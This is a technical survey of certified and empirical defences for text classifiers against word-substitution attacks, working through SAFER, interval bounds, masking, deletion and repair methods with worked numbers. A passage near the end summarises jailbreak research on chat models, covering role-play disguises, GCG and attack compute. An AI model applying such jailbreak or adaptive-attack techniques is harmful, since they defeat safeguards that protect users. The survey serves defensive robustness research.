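Adversarial training does not show whether a longer search or an unfamiliar attack would still succeed. For some texts, a certified method can prove that no change from a stated set will flip the label. In 2020, one such method, SAFER, certified 87.35% of a sample of IMDB reviews. When Gupta and colleagues later attacked SAFER with TextFooler on SST-2 sentences, its accuracy under attack was 8.7%.

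The two figures are compatible because they come from different datasets and TextFooler can use words that SAFER's proof does not cover. Newer methods cover more kinds of change, but usually only two or three edits in a whole film review.

### What the proof has to cover

Let *S*(*x*) be the set of texts that an attacker can reach from *x* through allowed changes. A classifier *f* is certifiably robust at *x*, whose true label is *y*, if

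*f*(*x′*) = *y* for every *x′* in *S*(*x*)

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let the attacker replace each word with any of up to eight near neighbours, found using word vectors tuned so that synonyms lie close together. A replacement must not make the text much less probable under a language model, but all the words may change at once. The median IMDB review then has 10³¹ possible versions, and the review with the most has 10²⁷¹.

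### Interval bound propagation on a two-word review

Jia and colleagues cover all these versions at once with interval bound propagation, a technique from image research. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every number inside the network, valid under any allowed combination of swaps. If the lower bound on the true label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no allowed combination of swaps can flip the label.

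Take the review "great film", where the attacker may change "great" to "terrific" and "film" to "movie". Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but these invented ones have two:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| great | 3 | 1 |
| terrific | 4 | 2 |
| *Range at the first position* | 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| film | 1 | 0 |
| movie | 0 | 0 |
| *Range at the second position* | 0 to 1 | 0 |

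Suppose the network has a single layer, which adds up the first numbers, subtracts the second numbers and then subtracts 0.5. The review counts as positive if the result is above zero. For a layer with weights *a*ⱼ and constant *b*, and inputs between *l*ⱼ and *u*ⱼ, the output lies within *r* of μ, where

μ = ½ Σⱼ *a*ⱼ(*l*ⱼ + *u*ⱼ) + *b*

*r* = ½ Σⱼ |*a*ⱼ|(*u*ⱼ − *l*ⱼ)

Here μ is 2 and *r* is 1.5, so the score lies between 0.5 and 3.5. All four versions of the review must be positive, so the review is certified.

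The computed range is wider than necessary because the method allows for a word with the vector (3, 2), which combines the first number of "great" with the second number of "terrific". No such word is on the list. "Great film" and "terrific film" both score 2.5, and the two versions with "movie" score 1.5. If the layer subtracted 1.5 instead of 0.5, all four versions would still be positive, but the computed range would run from −0.5 to 2.5 and the certificate would fail, so a missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists.

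### Why the intervals grow with depth

At each further layer, new ranges are computed from the old ones without recording how the numbers are related. Suppose two units in one layer always produce the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but the computed interval runs from −1 to 1. Multiplication widens the ranges further, since two numbers between 1 and 3 have a product between 1 and 9.

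This is a problem for large transformers such as BERT. Their attention layers multiply pairs of uncertain numbers and pass the results through a softmax, and BERT does this twelve times in a row. Jia and colleagues derived interval formulas for both operations but tested only small networks. On IMDB, their LSTM reached 63.0% certified accuracy, while their convolutional network reached 74.2%. They suspect the LSTM did worse because the bounds get looser along its long chain of computations.

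BERT also splits words into pieces, so a swap can change how many vectors enter the network, but the box in the example assumes one vector per word. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives this dependence on word vectors as a reason the interval method does not fit models like BERT.

Even for a small network, the intervals are almost useless after ordinary training. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep them narrow, by minimising

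(1 − κ)*L*(*x*) + κ*U*(*x*)

where *L* is the ordinary error and *U* is the interval method's upper bound on the worst-case error. The program raises κ gradually and starts with small boxes around the word vectors, which it expands to full size during training. Starting at full size cost five points of certified accuracy.

| Training of the convolutional network (IMDB) | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
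|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Extra copies with random swaps | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews that withstand every allowed combination of swaps lies between the values in the two columns. After interval training, these values are less than a point apart, so a better search of the allowed swaps could find very few additional reviews whose label can be flipped.

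Interval training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long as ordinary training. Checking the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, compared with over three hours for the genetic attack. The robust network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help.

Jia and colleagues found that giving all synonyms the same vector, so that swapping them cannot change the prediction, loses too much information. When they grouped every word with its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

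### SAFER: a vote that the attacker can only shift so far

SAFER uses *randomized smoothing*, which replaces the classifier's single prediction with a vote over its predictions on randomly altered copies of the text. The proof depends only on these votes, so it works for BERT or any other network.

Each word has two lists. The *synonym set* contains the words an attacker may substitute, which must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original. The *pool* contains up to 100 of the nearest words that chains of synonyms connect to the original. (The defender chooses this limit, which is unrelated to K, the size of the attacker's candidate list.) For each copy, SAFER replaces every word with a random draw from its pool and the classifier labels the result. SAFER then returns the label with the most votes.

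Suppose an attacker changes "excellent" to "admirable", and the pools of these two words have 95 of their 100 words in common. Then 95% of the random draws for the attacked text could just as well have come from the original. The attacker can influence only the other 5%. If several words change, the shared fractions multiply. Let *o*ⱼ be the smallest overlap between the pool of word *j* and the pool of any of its allowed synonyms. No label's share of the vote can then move by more than

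*D* = 1 − *o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₗ

where *l* is the number of words. In the worst case the true label loses *D* and the runner-up gains *D*, so the certificate requires

*p*(true label) − *p*(runner-up) > 2*D*

Suppose the overlaps in "The soup was excellent and the staff were friendly" are 0.95 for "excellent", 0.90 for "friendly" and 0.98 for "staff", and no other word has an allowed synonym. Their product is 0.838, so *D* is 0.162 and "positive" must lead by more than 0.324.

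Nobody can compute the exact vote shares, because there are too many possible copies. Ye and colleagues draw 5,000 and subtract an allowance for bad luck in the sample:

2√[(ln(1/δ) + ln *C*) / (2*n*)]

Here *n* is the number of copies, *C* is the number of labels, and δ is the accepted risk of a false certificate. With two labels and δ = 0.01, the allowance is 0.046.

| Votes for "positive" and "negative" | Lead | Lead minus 2*D* | After the sampling allowance | Certificate |
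|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 and 700 | 0.720 | 0.396 | 0.350 | Yes |
| 3,400 and 1,600 | 0.360 | 0.036 | −0.010 | No |

The sentence with 3,400 votes may well be safe, but 5,000 copies are too few to show it. With 20,000 copies, the allowance would halve to 0.023, and the same vote shares would be enough to show that the sentence is safe.

With δ = 0.01, a text with no true guarantee has at most a 1% chance of getting a certificate, so on average these mistakes can add at most one percentage point to certified accuracy. Interval bounds do not carry this risk. SAFER's guarantee also applies to the exact vote shares, but a working service would have to estimate them by sampling copies for every query. If the vote is close, an unlucky sample can still produce the wrong label.

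The method works on IMDB reviews, which have more than 200 words, even though the formula seems to rule out long texts. With 14 replaceable words that each have an overlap of 0.95, *D* is already 0.51, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough. The way Ye and colleagues build the pools probably explains why the method still works. If a chain of synonyms connects no more than 100 words, they all share one pool and their overlap is exactly 1, so swapping one for another does not affect the vote.

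The pool size involves a trade-off, shown here for a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Words in the pool | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Small pools overlap too little, and very large ones replace so many words with poor substitutes that the classifier can no longer classify the text reliably. With BERT and pools of 100, certified accuracy rose to 87.35%, compared with 79.7% for the best interval-trained network. On Amazon reviews with five labels, SAFER's certified accuracy with a convolutional network was only 24.9%, still well above the interval method's 14.0%.

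### The same randomness without a proof

RS&V also votes over copies with random synonyms, but it gives no worst-case guarantee, and its 25 copies would be too few to prove much. Under SAFER's formula, the sampling allowance for 25 copies and two labels would be 0.65, so a unanimous vote would give a certificate only if *D* were below 0.17.

For masking, the proof rests on a different kind of overlap. If the masks happen to cover every word that the attacker changed, the original and the attacked text produce exactly the same copy. RanMASK, the certified method that leaves its blanks unfilled, masks as much as 90% of the words for this reason. In a news item of 40 words, four then stay visible. If the attacker has changed three words, the chance that none of them is visible is

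C(37, 4) / C(40, 4) = 0.72

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *n*. With six changed words the chance is still 0.51. So if every masked copy of the original gets the right label, more than half the copies of the attacked text must get it too. With seven changed words the chance falls to 0.45, and the guarantee disappears.

MaskPure masks only 30% of the words in each copy of a text, so a single altered word stays visible in 70% of the copies. A proof must assume that the classifier mislabels all of those, so it cannot certify the label against even one swapped word. In practice the classifier still labels many of them correctly, which is why light masking can repair texts well without providing a certificate.

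SAFER's guarantee holds even if the attacker changes every word, as long as each replacement is on a list. RanMASK needs no list, because a mask hides any word equally well, but its guarantee covers only a limited number of changed words.

### Why 87.35% and 8.7% can both be right

Undefended BERT scored 4.8% in the same tests by Gupta and colleagues, so SAFER gave the SST-2 sentences very little protection.

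The change of dataset probably explains part of the gap. A random draw from a pool of 100 words can easily replace the one adjective that decides a short sentence's label. But a short sentence gives the attacker fewer words to change, which should make *D* smaller. It isn't safe to assume that the share of certifiable sentences in SST-2 is near either 87% or zero.

The dataset cannot be the whole explanation, because SAFER kept only 39.5% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB in the 2021 benchmark of Li and colleagues. Part of the gap between this result and the certified 87.35% arises because the benchmark averaged probabilities, while the certificate applies to votes.

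TextFooler's word list also has a lower similarity limit than SAFER's (0.7 versus 0.8), so the attack can use a substitute with a similarity of 0.75 that the proof doesn't cover. SAFER did much better in the benchmark when it used the same synonyms as the attacker, so the mismatch between lists considerably weakens its defense.

Ye and colleagues write that SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35%, but this follows only if TextFooler keeps to the certified synonym sets. They leave attacks that use words outside these sets to future work, and suggest adding a general "unknown word" token to every set as a simple first step. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, criticise most certified defences for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

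A cleaner experiment would be to certify a set of SST-2 sentences, attack the same sentences, and record whether each successful attack used only swaps on the list. If such attacks changed the labels of certified sentences more often than δ allows, there would be an error in the proof or the software.

### Three recent methods

Newer work takes three directions. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) allows insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. *CluCERT* (December 2025) applies smoothing to a large language model. *S-GBT* (Bouri and colleagues, June 2026) returns to bounds computed from the network itself.

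| | AdaptDel | CluCERT | S-GBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed changes | A limited number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions | A limited number of word substitutions | Any number of swaps, with up to 8 neighbours per word |
| Classifier | RoBERTa | GPT-3.5 | Convolutional network or BiLSTM |
| Certified result | 2.86 edits per IMDB review on average | 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News, on average | No certified accuracy reported |
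| Clean accuracy | 88.0% on IMDB (93.5% undefended) | 91.0% on SST-2 and 84.3% on AG News, but with Vicuna instead of GPT-3.5 | 63.3% on Yahoo with the convolutional network (72.6% undefended) |
| Cost | 5,000 copies and 2.9 seconds per IMDB review | 1,000 altered copies per text | Extra terms in the training objective; no extra copies at the time of use |

### AdaptDel: deleting most of the text

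AdaptDel makes each copy by deleting words at random, and RoBERTa labels what is left. If the deletions remove every word the attacker inserted or substituted, the edited text can produce the same copy as the original. Because deletion changes the length of the text, the argument also covers insertions and deletions, unlike arguments based on masking or synonym swaps.

CERT-ED, an earlier version of AdaptDel, deleted a fixed share of the words. AdaptDel deletes a larger share of longer texts, which have more words to spare. In the main IMDB setting, it deletes at least 90% of every review and keeps about 23 words of a long one, so it deletes 95% of a 460-word review. If only substitutions are allowed, the same reasoning as for masks shows that raising the deletion rate from 90% to 95% increases the largest number of changes a certificate could cover from 6 to 13.

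The average certificate is much smaller, because the vote is rarely unanimous and misclassified texts count as zero. Huang and colleagues plot certified accuracy as a curve, since it depends on how much change the certificate must cover. At one point on that curve, half of the IMDB reviews had certificates covering at least 10¹⁴·⁸ altered texts, all at 95% confidence. This is far fewer than the 10³¹ versions of a typical review in the interval study, but AdaptDel's versions can contain any word.

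Heavier deletion gives larger certificates but lower clean accuracy. With a minimum deletion rate of 50%, AdaptDel labelled 94.6% of clean IMDB reviews correctly but certified only 0.34 edits on average. With a minimum of 95%, it labelled 85.3% correctly and certified 4.26 edits. Spam emails were much easier to certify. A version called AdaptDel+, which searches for a good deletion rate for each range of lengths, certified 12.35 edits per email on average with 96.9% clean accuracy, compared with 98.0% for undefended RoBERTa.

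The method takes less computing time than one might expect because the copies are so short. AdaptDel needed 2.9 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 13.3 for RanMASK. Training AdaptDel on IMDB took about 71 minutes, compared with 129 for ordinary RoBERTa. Still, a mail service could not use seconds of graphics-card time on every message, but it might certify a few disputed ones.

Huang and colleagues also ran live attacks on 200 texts per dataset, with 100 copies per query instead of 5,000:

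| Defence | IMDB, before attack | IMDB, after TextFooler | Spam, before attack | Spam, after TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptDel | 86.0% | 48.5% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| CERT-ED | 88.0% | 53.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| RanMASK | 88.0% | 43.0% | 96.5% | 93.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.0% | 10.0% | 97.0% | 51.0% |

AdaptDel's larger certificates brought no visible gain over CERT-ED on IMDB, given a margin of error of about seven points. This is not surprising, because TextFooler changed roughly 13 words per IMDB review in its original test on BERT, far more than the 2.86 edits an average certificate covers. All three deletion and masking methods did much better than FreeLB, but Huang and colleagues did not test the stronger FreeLB++.

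### CluCERT: certificates for a large language model

CluCERT first uses a language model to pick out the most important words and drops the rest. It then makes copies of the shortened text by masking random words and filling the gaps with synonyms from WordNet and similar sources. It clusters the copies by their sentence vectors and keeps only the largest cluster. GPT-3.5 labels the remaining copies, and the vote among these labels determines how many substitutions the certificate covers.

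CluCERT takes synonyms from a dictionary, which made it about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, an earlier method that uses a language model to fill the gaps. Its certificates were also slightly larger, averaging 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News, compared with 1.38 and 3.08 for SelfDenoise. RanMASK averaged 1.24 and 2.78 with the same shortening step.

However, these figures are closer to estimates than to proofs, because the certificate covers only changes to the shortened text. An attacker changes the full text, and one change there might alter which words are kept when it is shortened.

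The formula also contains a stability factor γ, which should describe how often an altered word changes the prediction in the worst case. Nobody can observe this directly, so CluCERT uses the winning label's share of the vote instead. CluCERT justifies this in its appendix by assuming that the prediction is roughly independent of whether an altered word remains in the copy, but an attacker chooses words because they affect the prediction.

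The clustering step also casts doubt on the certificate. The proof limits how far an attack can move the vote over *all* the copies, but the algorithm applies that limit to the copies left after clustering. Discarding outliers tends to increase the winning label's lead, which enlarges the certificate. An attack might change how the copies cluster, and the proof does not bound that effect.

### S-GBT: a bound, but no certified accuracy

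S-GBT adds penalties during training that keep the slope and curvature of the network's scores low. If the resulting bound on how far each score can move is less than half the highest score's lead over the second highest, the label cannot change. Bouri and colleagues could therefore count the texts that pass this test, as Jia and colleagues did with intervals.

Their headline result, "90.7% certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo, is the accuracy of a convolutional network under the PSO attack on 1,000 questions the network had already labelled correctly. A stronger attack could lower it, so it is not a certified figure. The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud call certified in their 2025 paper, which penalised only the slope, has the same problem. Both that figure and its 16.7-point lead over interval training match the S-GBT paper's results for the earlier method under PSO.

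The denominator also matters, because S-GBT's clean accuracy on Yahoo was only 63.3%. If its 90.7% score under attack counts only the questions it first labelled correctly, it withstands the attack on about 57% of all questions. The scores for rival defences seem to count all texts. On IMDB, the interval-trained network has 81.7% clean accuracy and 76.0% under the genetic attack, almost exactly what Jia and colleagues measured on all their test reviews. If the other rows also count all texts, S-GBT's 57% on Yahoo is only slightly above interval training (54.8%) and below the earlier slope-only method (67.3%), which S-GBT reportedly beats by 23.4 points.

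The method also depends on the type of network. Bouri and colleagues note that the curvature penalty has no effect on convolutional networks with the common ReLU activation, because ReLU's curvature is zero almost everywhere. They have not extended the method to transformers.

### Changes outside the certificate

None of these guarantees covers free paraphrase. "The staff were lovely and I have never had better soup" keeps the meaning of the restaurant sentence but reorders it and replaces most of its words. A synonym certificate does not apply to a text with a different structure. An edit certificate would apply only if it covered far more than two or three edits.

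Some certificates also cover changes that *should* flip the label. If a classifier labels "The soup was excellent" positive and has a one-edit certificate for that sentence, it must also label "The soup was terrible" positive. On short texts, a certificate that allows too many edits therefore guarantees mistakes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a rough substitute for measuring meaning. Synonym lists reduce this problem but do not remove it, because a word's listed neighbours often fit a different sense of the word.

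A certificate for an incoming message does not show that the predicted label is correct. Certified accuracy is measured on test texts with known labels, but a deployed classifier receives messages without them. If an attacker has already flipped the label with a word outside the synonym set, SAFER could certify that allowed synonym swaps in the altered message won't change the wrong label.

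## How the approaches compare when the tests are set side by side

On AG News under TextFooler, reported accuracy is 92.1% for RAPID, 73.0% for ATINTER and 51.5% for FreeLB++. The tests differed too much to rank the methods by these figures. RAPID repaired ready-made adversarial texts, whereas ATINTER and FreeLB++ faced live attacks. The attack on FreeLB++ was also limited in how many words it could change.

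The table shows one result per system. If a study tested news topic classification against the TextFooler attack, the table uses that result. A "pass" is one run of the text through a BERT-sized network.

| System | What it changes | Test | Attack | Labels | Undefended | Defended | Clean | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and vote | Wording | Fixed set | TextFooler | 4 | 0% | 70.7% | – | 109 s per flagged text |
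| RAPID | Wording, weights | Fixed set | TextFooler | 4 | 50.5% | 92.1% | 94.3% | 1.3 s per flagged text |
| RS&V | Wording | Fixed set | TextFooler | 4 | 61.3% | 92.5% | Under 1 point lost | 26 passes |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrase | Wording | Fixed set | TextFooler, K = 50 | 4 | 19.4% | 52.7% | – | One call to GPT-3.5 |
| GPT-2 rewriters | Wording | Fixed set | TextFooler | 4 | 17.3% | 81.9% | 88.8% | Three rewritings |
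| Random masking | Wording, weights | Live | TextFooler, K = 50 | 4 | 19.4% | 34.9% | 90.6% | 20 passes |
| MaskPure, averaged | Wording | Live | TextFooler, K = 50 | 4 | 16.5% | 53.5% | – | 22 passes |
| ATINTER | Wording | Live | TextFooler | 4 | 18.2% | 73.0% | 94.7% | 95 ms |
| DiffuseDef | Hidden state, weights | Live | TextFooler, K = 50 | 4 | 10.2% | 84.5% | 94.8% | About 6 passes |
| PURE | Hidden state, weights | Live | TextFooler | 2 | 6.3% | 30.4% | 90.9% | 1.1 passes |
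| SHIELD | Last layer | Live | TextFooler | 4 | 18.2% | 20.1% | 92.4% | 22 ms |
| FreeLB++ | Weights | Live | TextFooler, K = 50 | 4 | 19.1% | 51.5% | 95.1% | 1 pass |
| SAFER, averaged | Wording | Live | TextFooler, K = 50 | 4 | 19.1% | 31.8% | 94.3% | 100 passes |
| Interval training | Weights | Proof | Up to 8 synonyms per word | 2 | 0.1% | 74.2% | 81% | 1 pass |

The translation row uses News Aggregator headlines, the PURE row uses SST-2, and the interval row uses IMDB. Dong and colleagues counted only texts that had already fooled the classifier, so their undefended score is zero by definition. The ATINTER and SHIELD scores are 100 minus the attack's success rate. For GPT-3.5, the table uses the prompt that did not contain the correct label.

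### What the undefended scores reveal

The undefended scores range from 10.2% to 61.3%, a wide spread given that most rows test the same attack on a similar classifier and the same news items. The RS&V study's score is high, evidently because its attack was weak. RAPID's 50.5% is high because Yang and Li measured it on a network that already had some adversarial training. Without that training, the network scored 16.1%, similar to undefended BERT elsewhere.

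An undefended classifier can also score about the same under attacks with different rules. BERT kept 19.1% in the 2021 benchmark and 19.4% in the random-masking study. But the benchmark required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, while Li, Song and Qiu accepted 0.5 on AG News. The looser limit may hardly matter for undefended BERT because it is so easy to fool. Against a defended classifier, the attack has to try more candidate words, and the looser limit allows some that the benchmark would have rejected. FreeLB++'s lead over random masking on AG News may therefore be partly due to the different similarity limits.

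SAFER's score can depend heavily on the test. On AG News under TextFooler, it scored 15.7% when Gupta and colleagues tested it with unlimited queries, and 78.6% when Li and colleagues let it return votes. The first score makes SAFER look worse than no defence, while the second makes it look better than ATINTER.

Comparisons that use copied scores can also be misleading. Moraffah and colleagues list FreeLB++'s benchmark score on IMDB next to an undefended model's score from a different test, which makes FreeLB++'s gain look about seven points larger than it was.

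In the random-masking study's results table, all five scores for undefended RoBERTa are identical on IMDB and AG News, including a clean accuracy of 97.3%. One row is almost certainly a copying error, so the gains reported for RoBERTa are unreliable on at least one of the datasets.

The fairest comparison between repair and adversarial training in the table is probably ATINTER against FreeLB++. Both defended BERT on AG News in a live test with TextFooler, and the undefended scores were similar. If both are scored as 100 minus the attack's success rate, ATINTER raised BERT from 18.2% to 73.0%, and FreeLB++ raised it from 20.4% to 54.0%. But ATINTER had trained on TextFooler's output. Under TextBugger, which neither had trained on, ATINTER gained 16 points and FreeLB++ gained 34. ATINTER's lead under TextFooler therefore doesn't show that it is the better defence overall, though the undefended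 scores under TextBugger (47.7% and 25.0%) differ too much to say which is better against that attack.

### Why ready-made texts favour repair

When repair is tested on a fixed set of adversarial texts, it often only has to undo the last small change that pushed each text across the decision boundary, but a live attack keeps changing the text until the repaired version is also misclassified.

Suppose a review is positive and the attack swaps one word at a time. These probabilities of "positive" are invented:

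| Words swapped | Bare classifier | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The fixed-set test uses the version with two swaps, which repair handles easily. A live attack continues to four swaps and succeeds. Repair still forces the attacker to change twice as many words, which the fixed-set score doesn't measure. The attack would have failed if the review had only three words worth changing.

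An attacker can also try several wordings of the same review. Suppose repair corrects 90% of the wordings that fool the bare classifier, and the attacker can find 20 such wordings for each review. If each wording has an independent 10% chance of surviving repair, at least one survives for 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88), so repair withstands a live attack on only 12% of them. If repair instead corrects every wording for 90% of the reviews and none for the rest, it withstands the attack on 90%. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, and a score on a fixed set of adversarial texts can't show where.

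Results vary widely in the few direct comparisons. When TextFooler could query the defenses on a convolutional network, FGWS lost 27 points and RS&V lost one.

Dong and colleagues suggest that a classifier that is easier to attack is also easier to repair. They point to TextBugger attacks, which succeeded on 78% of texts against FastText, a simple word-based classifier, and 55% against TextCNN, while the repair rates were 74% and 67.5%, respectively. If they are right, a high repair rate might partly reflect a fragile classifier. But the pattern doesn't hold across all four networks, because the LSTM and the BiLSTM were easier to attack than TextCNN but harder to repair.

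Live tests can also make repair look weaker than it is, because a longer search damages the text more. In one example from Li, Song and Qiu, TextFooler fooled BERT with only four changes. Against random masking, it changed about twenty words and still failed, leaving phrases such as "I know the wonderful general sense to knows". If that attack had succeeded, the test would have counted it against the defence, though few readers would call the text a natural review. A live score is more informative when reported with the share of words changed and some human labels.

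### Adaptive attacks

TextFooler uses the same ranking method and synonym list against every defence. Tramèr and colleagues showed why this matters for image classifiers in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), where they broke thirteen published defences that their inventors had already tried to test adaptively. No standard attack worked well on all thirteen, so they looked for the weakest part of each defence and built an attack around it.

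Tests on language models have given similar results. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which adaptive attacks broke twelve recent defences, mostly with success rates above 90%, although the original tests had reported almost no failures. Those attacks had more freedom than a synonym swap, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to text classifiers, but text-classifier defences that haven't been tested against adaptive attacks are probably also weaker than their reported results suggest.

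Text repair has rarely been tested against adaptive attacks. Dong and colleagues adapted TextBugger to get past their detector, but not to find texts that the vote would repair wrongly. Bhandari and Chen built translation into their attacks, which then kept most of their success. ATINTER, random masking, MaskPure and DiffuseDef were tested against live attacks that did not exploit how the defence works, and the main results for RAPID come from ready-made texts. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that text researchers could borrow existing methods from image research, which attack through a purifier by computing gradients through it one segment at a time.

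### Random defences and noisy answers

Random repair adds noise to the probabilities that TextFooler compares, but an attacker can average much of it away. Suppose one synonym lowers the correct label's probability by 0.05 and another by 0.02, and each answer has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker who queries each synonym once picks the more damaging one only about two times in three, but one who averages 25 queries for each picks it 98% of the time.

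Repeating queries uses up more of the attacker's query budget, but the budget often allows some repetition. The 2021 benchmark permitted about 2,200 queries for an average news item, and attacks on SAFER used about 350, so an attacker could have sent every query six times without reaching the limit.

Randomness can also make a defence look worse than it is, because an attack stops and counts as a success at the first wrong label. If every altered version of a text had only a 1% chance of getting a wrong label, an attack that tried 350 versions would find at least one 97% of the time. Submitting that version again would nearly always give the right label. A fair test of a random defence would therefore let the attacker average repeated answers, then resubmit the successful text several times to measure how often the classifier mislabels it.

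### Counting the attacker's compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues propose measuring robustness by how much computing an attack needs. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to write something it should refuse. For a network with *N* parameters and a text of *L* tokens, they estimate one forward pass at

*C* ≈ 2*NL*

arithmetic operations, and a backward pass at about twice that. They add up the cost of every step, including any model that helps write the attack, and plot the share of successful attacks against average compute. The main summary figure, *C*@τ, is the compute at which the attack first succeeds on a share τ of the prompts.

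Measuring the compute an attack needs can reveal differences that its success rate misses. A low-compute attack that wraps requests in stock disguises, such as role play, succeeded within ten queries on 99% of prompts against a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and on 94% against one with 7 billion. But the compute needed to reach 50% success rose from 8.2 trillion operations on the smaller model to 22.8 trillion on the larger one. For the gradient attack GCG, it rose from 20 to 400 trillion. The tests did not include adaptive attacks or text classifiers.

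For repair, the curve would show the share of labels TextFooler flips as it uses more compute. The published studies give only averages, but these allow a rough estimate of the compute per successful attack on AG News. Each figure in the table is the average number of queries divided by the success rate, then multiplied by the number of passes per query. ATINTER's rewriter is about twice BERT's size, so each query takes about as much compute as three BERT passes.

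| System | Queries per text | Attack success | Queries per success | Passes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 317 | 80% | 400 | 400 |
| FreeLB++ | 419 | 46% | 900 | 900 |
| SAFER, averaged | 350 | 66% | 530 | 53,000 |
| ATINTER | 520 | 27% | 1,900 | 5,800 |
| DiffuseDef | 877 | 11% | 8,100 | 48,000 |

(The undefended row is from the 2021 benchmark. Undefended BERT comes out at about 400 queries per success in the ATINTER and DiffuseDef studies too.)

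The attack beat SAFER more often than it beat FreeLB++ and with fewer queries, but it needed nearly 60 times as many passes. Counting passes makes SAFER look like the strongest defence in the table because SAFER is slow and runs many passes for each query. Adding a large network that does nothing useful in front of BERT would raise the figure just as effectively.

The best measure of an attacker's effort also depends on who runs the classifier. If the attacker has a copy of the system, the attacker runs every pass. If the attacker queries somebody else's service, the defender runs the passes, and the attacker only waits for the responses and pays whatever the service charges. In that case, queries per success is the better measure of the attacker's effort, and the number of passes is closer to a measure of the defender's computing costs.

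### Choosing a defence for a particular service

A defender who can reach the classifier only through an interface cannot use most of the methods in the table, because FreeLB++, RAPID, DiffuseDef, PURE, SHIELD and interval training all need to change or read the network itself. Rewriters, MaskPure and RS&V can run outside it. If the service charges per call, their costs differ widely, because ATINTER sends one text to the classifier, MaskPure sends 11 and RS&V sends 26.

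A company with many classifiers might prefer one shared rewriter. Gupta and colleagues trained ATINTER on attacks against a BERT for SST-2 and then used the same rewriter elsewhere:

| Classifier and data | Undefended | With the shared rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 5.0% | 25.1% |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 2.9% | 17.8% |
| ALBERT, SST-2 | 4.2% | 19.0% |
| BERT, MR film reviews | 10.7% | 29.3% |
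| BERT, AG News | 18.2% | 30.8% |
| BERT, MNLI | 1.1% | 2.8% |

The rewriter helped RoBERTa about as much as BERT, the classifier it was trained for, but transfer between tasks was less reliable. A rewriter trained on SST-2 did better on MR than one trained on MR itself (21.1%), probably because SST-2 has over six times as many training texts. On news, it achieved less than a quarter of the gain of a rewriter trained on news, and on MNLI it was nearly useless. Training first on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences with randomly swapped words added more than 2.5 points, which suggests that a general rewriter could improve without data from every task.

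FreeLB++ is the obvious starting point for a service with tight response times because it adds no delay. PURE adds about 10%. Using a detector also keeps the average time low. At RAPID's reported speeds and false-alarm rate, an ordinary news item would take about 34 milliseconds on average, although the 2% that raise a false alarm would take over a second. ATINTER takes 95 milliseconds for every text.

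Average processing time rises quickly when an attack begins. Yang and Li processed 200 unaltered news items in 1.2 seconds, but 200 attacked ones took between 260 and 299 seconds. A mail service that planned its capacity around normal traffic could fall far behind, so it would need a limit on how many repairs it runs at once and a rule for handling the rest.

These scores are not enough to justify relying on repair alone when a label has serious consequences. If a label can get someone's account closed, a person should probably review every case in which repair changes the label, and should see the original text. Gupta and colleagues urge anyone working on toxicity or hate speech to test ATINTER thoroughly on that task before using it, because they had tried it only on reviews, news and sentence pairs.

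### Combining repair with adversarial training

A defender with access to the weights can use both approaches. Three studies give enough figures to see roughly what the combination adds under TextFooler:

| System and data | Neither | Training only | Repair only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuseDef, AG News (live) | 10.2% | 54.7% | 80.3% | 84.5% |
| RAPID, AG News (fixed set) | 16.1% | 50.5% | 87.3% | 92.1% |
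| RAPID, Yahoo (fixed set) | 0.4% | 13.6% | 56.7% | 70.5% |
| Random masking, IMDB, K = 12 (live) | 10% | – | 76% | 86% |

On AG News, adversarial training improves accuracy under attack much less when repair is already in use. In the DiffuseDef tests, training added 44 points alone but only four on top of repair. In the RAPID tests, it added 34 alone and five on top of repair. Part of the reason is that accuracy can't rise much above the clean score of about 94%, and repair had already closed most of the gap. The two defences presumably also correct the classification of many of the same texts, the ones closest to the decision boundary.

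On Yahoo, where repair left more room for improvement, adversarial training added 13 points alone and 14 on top of repair. RAPID's training also helps the repair step directly, since the detector caught 87% of TextFooler's texts with it and 79% without it. Against BAE on Yahoo, the network with adversarial training was less accurate than the one without it before repair (27.5% against 45.1%) but more accurate after repair (73.1% against 64.6%). Training can therefore be worth adding even when it doesn't seem to help by itself.

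The random-masking result rests on only 100 reviews, but Li, Song and Qiu found the same ten-point gain under BERT-ATTACK, from 67% to 77%.
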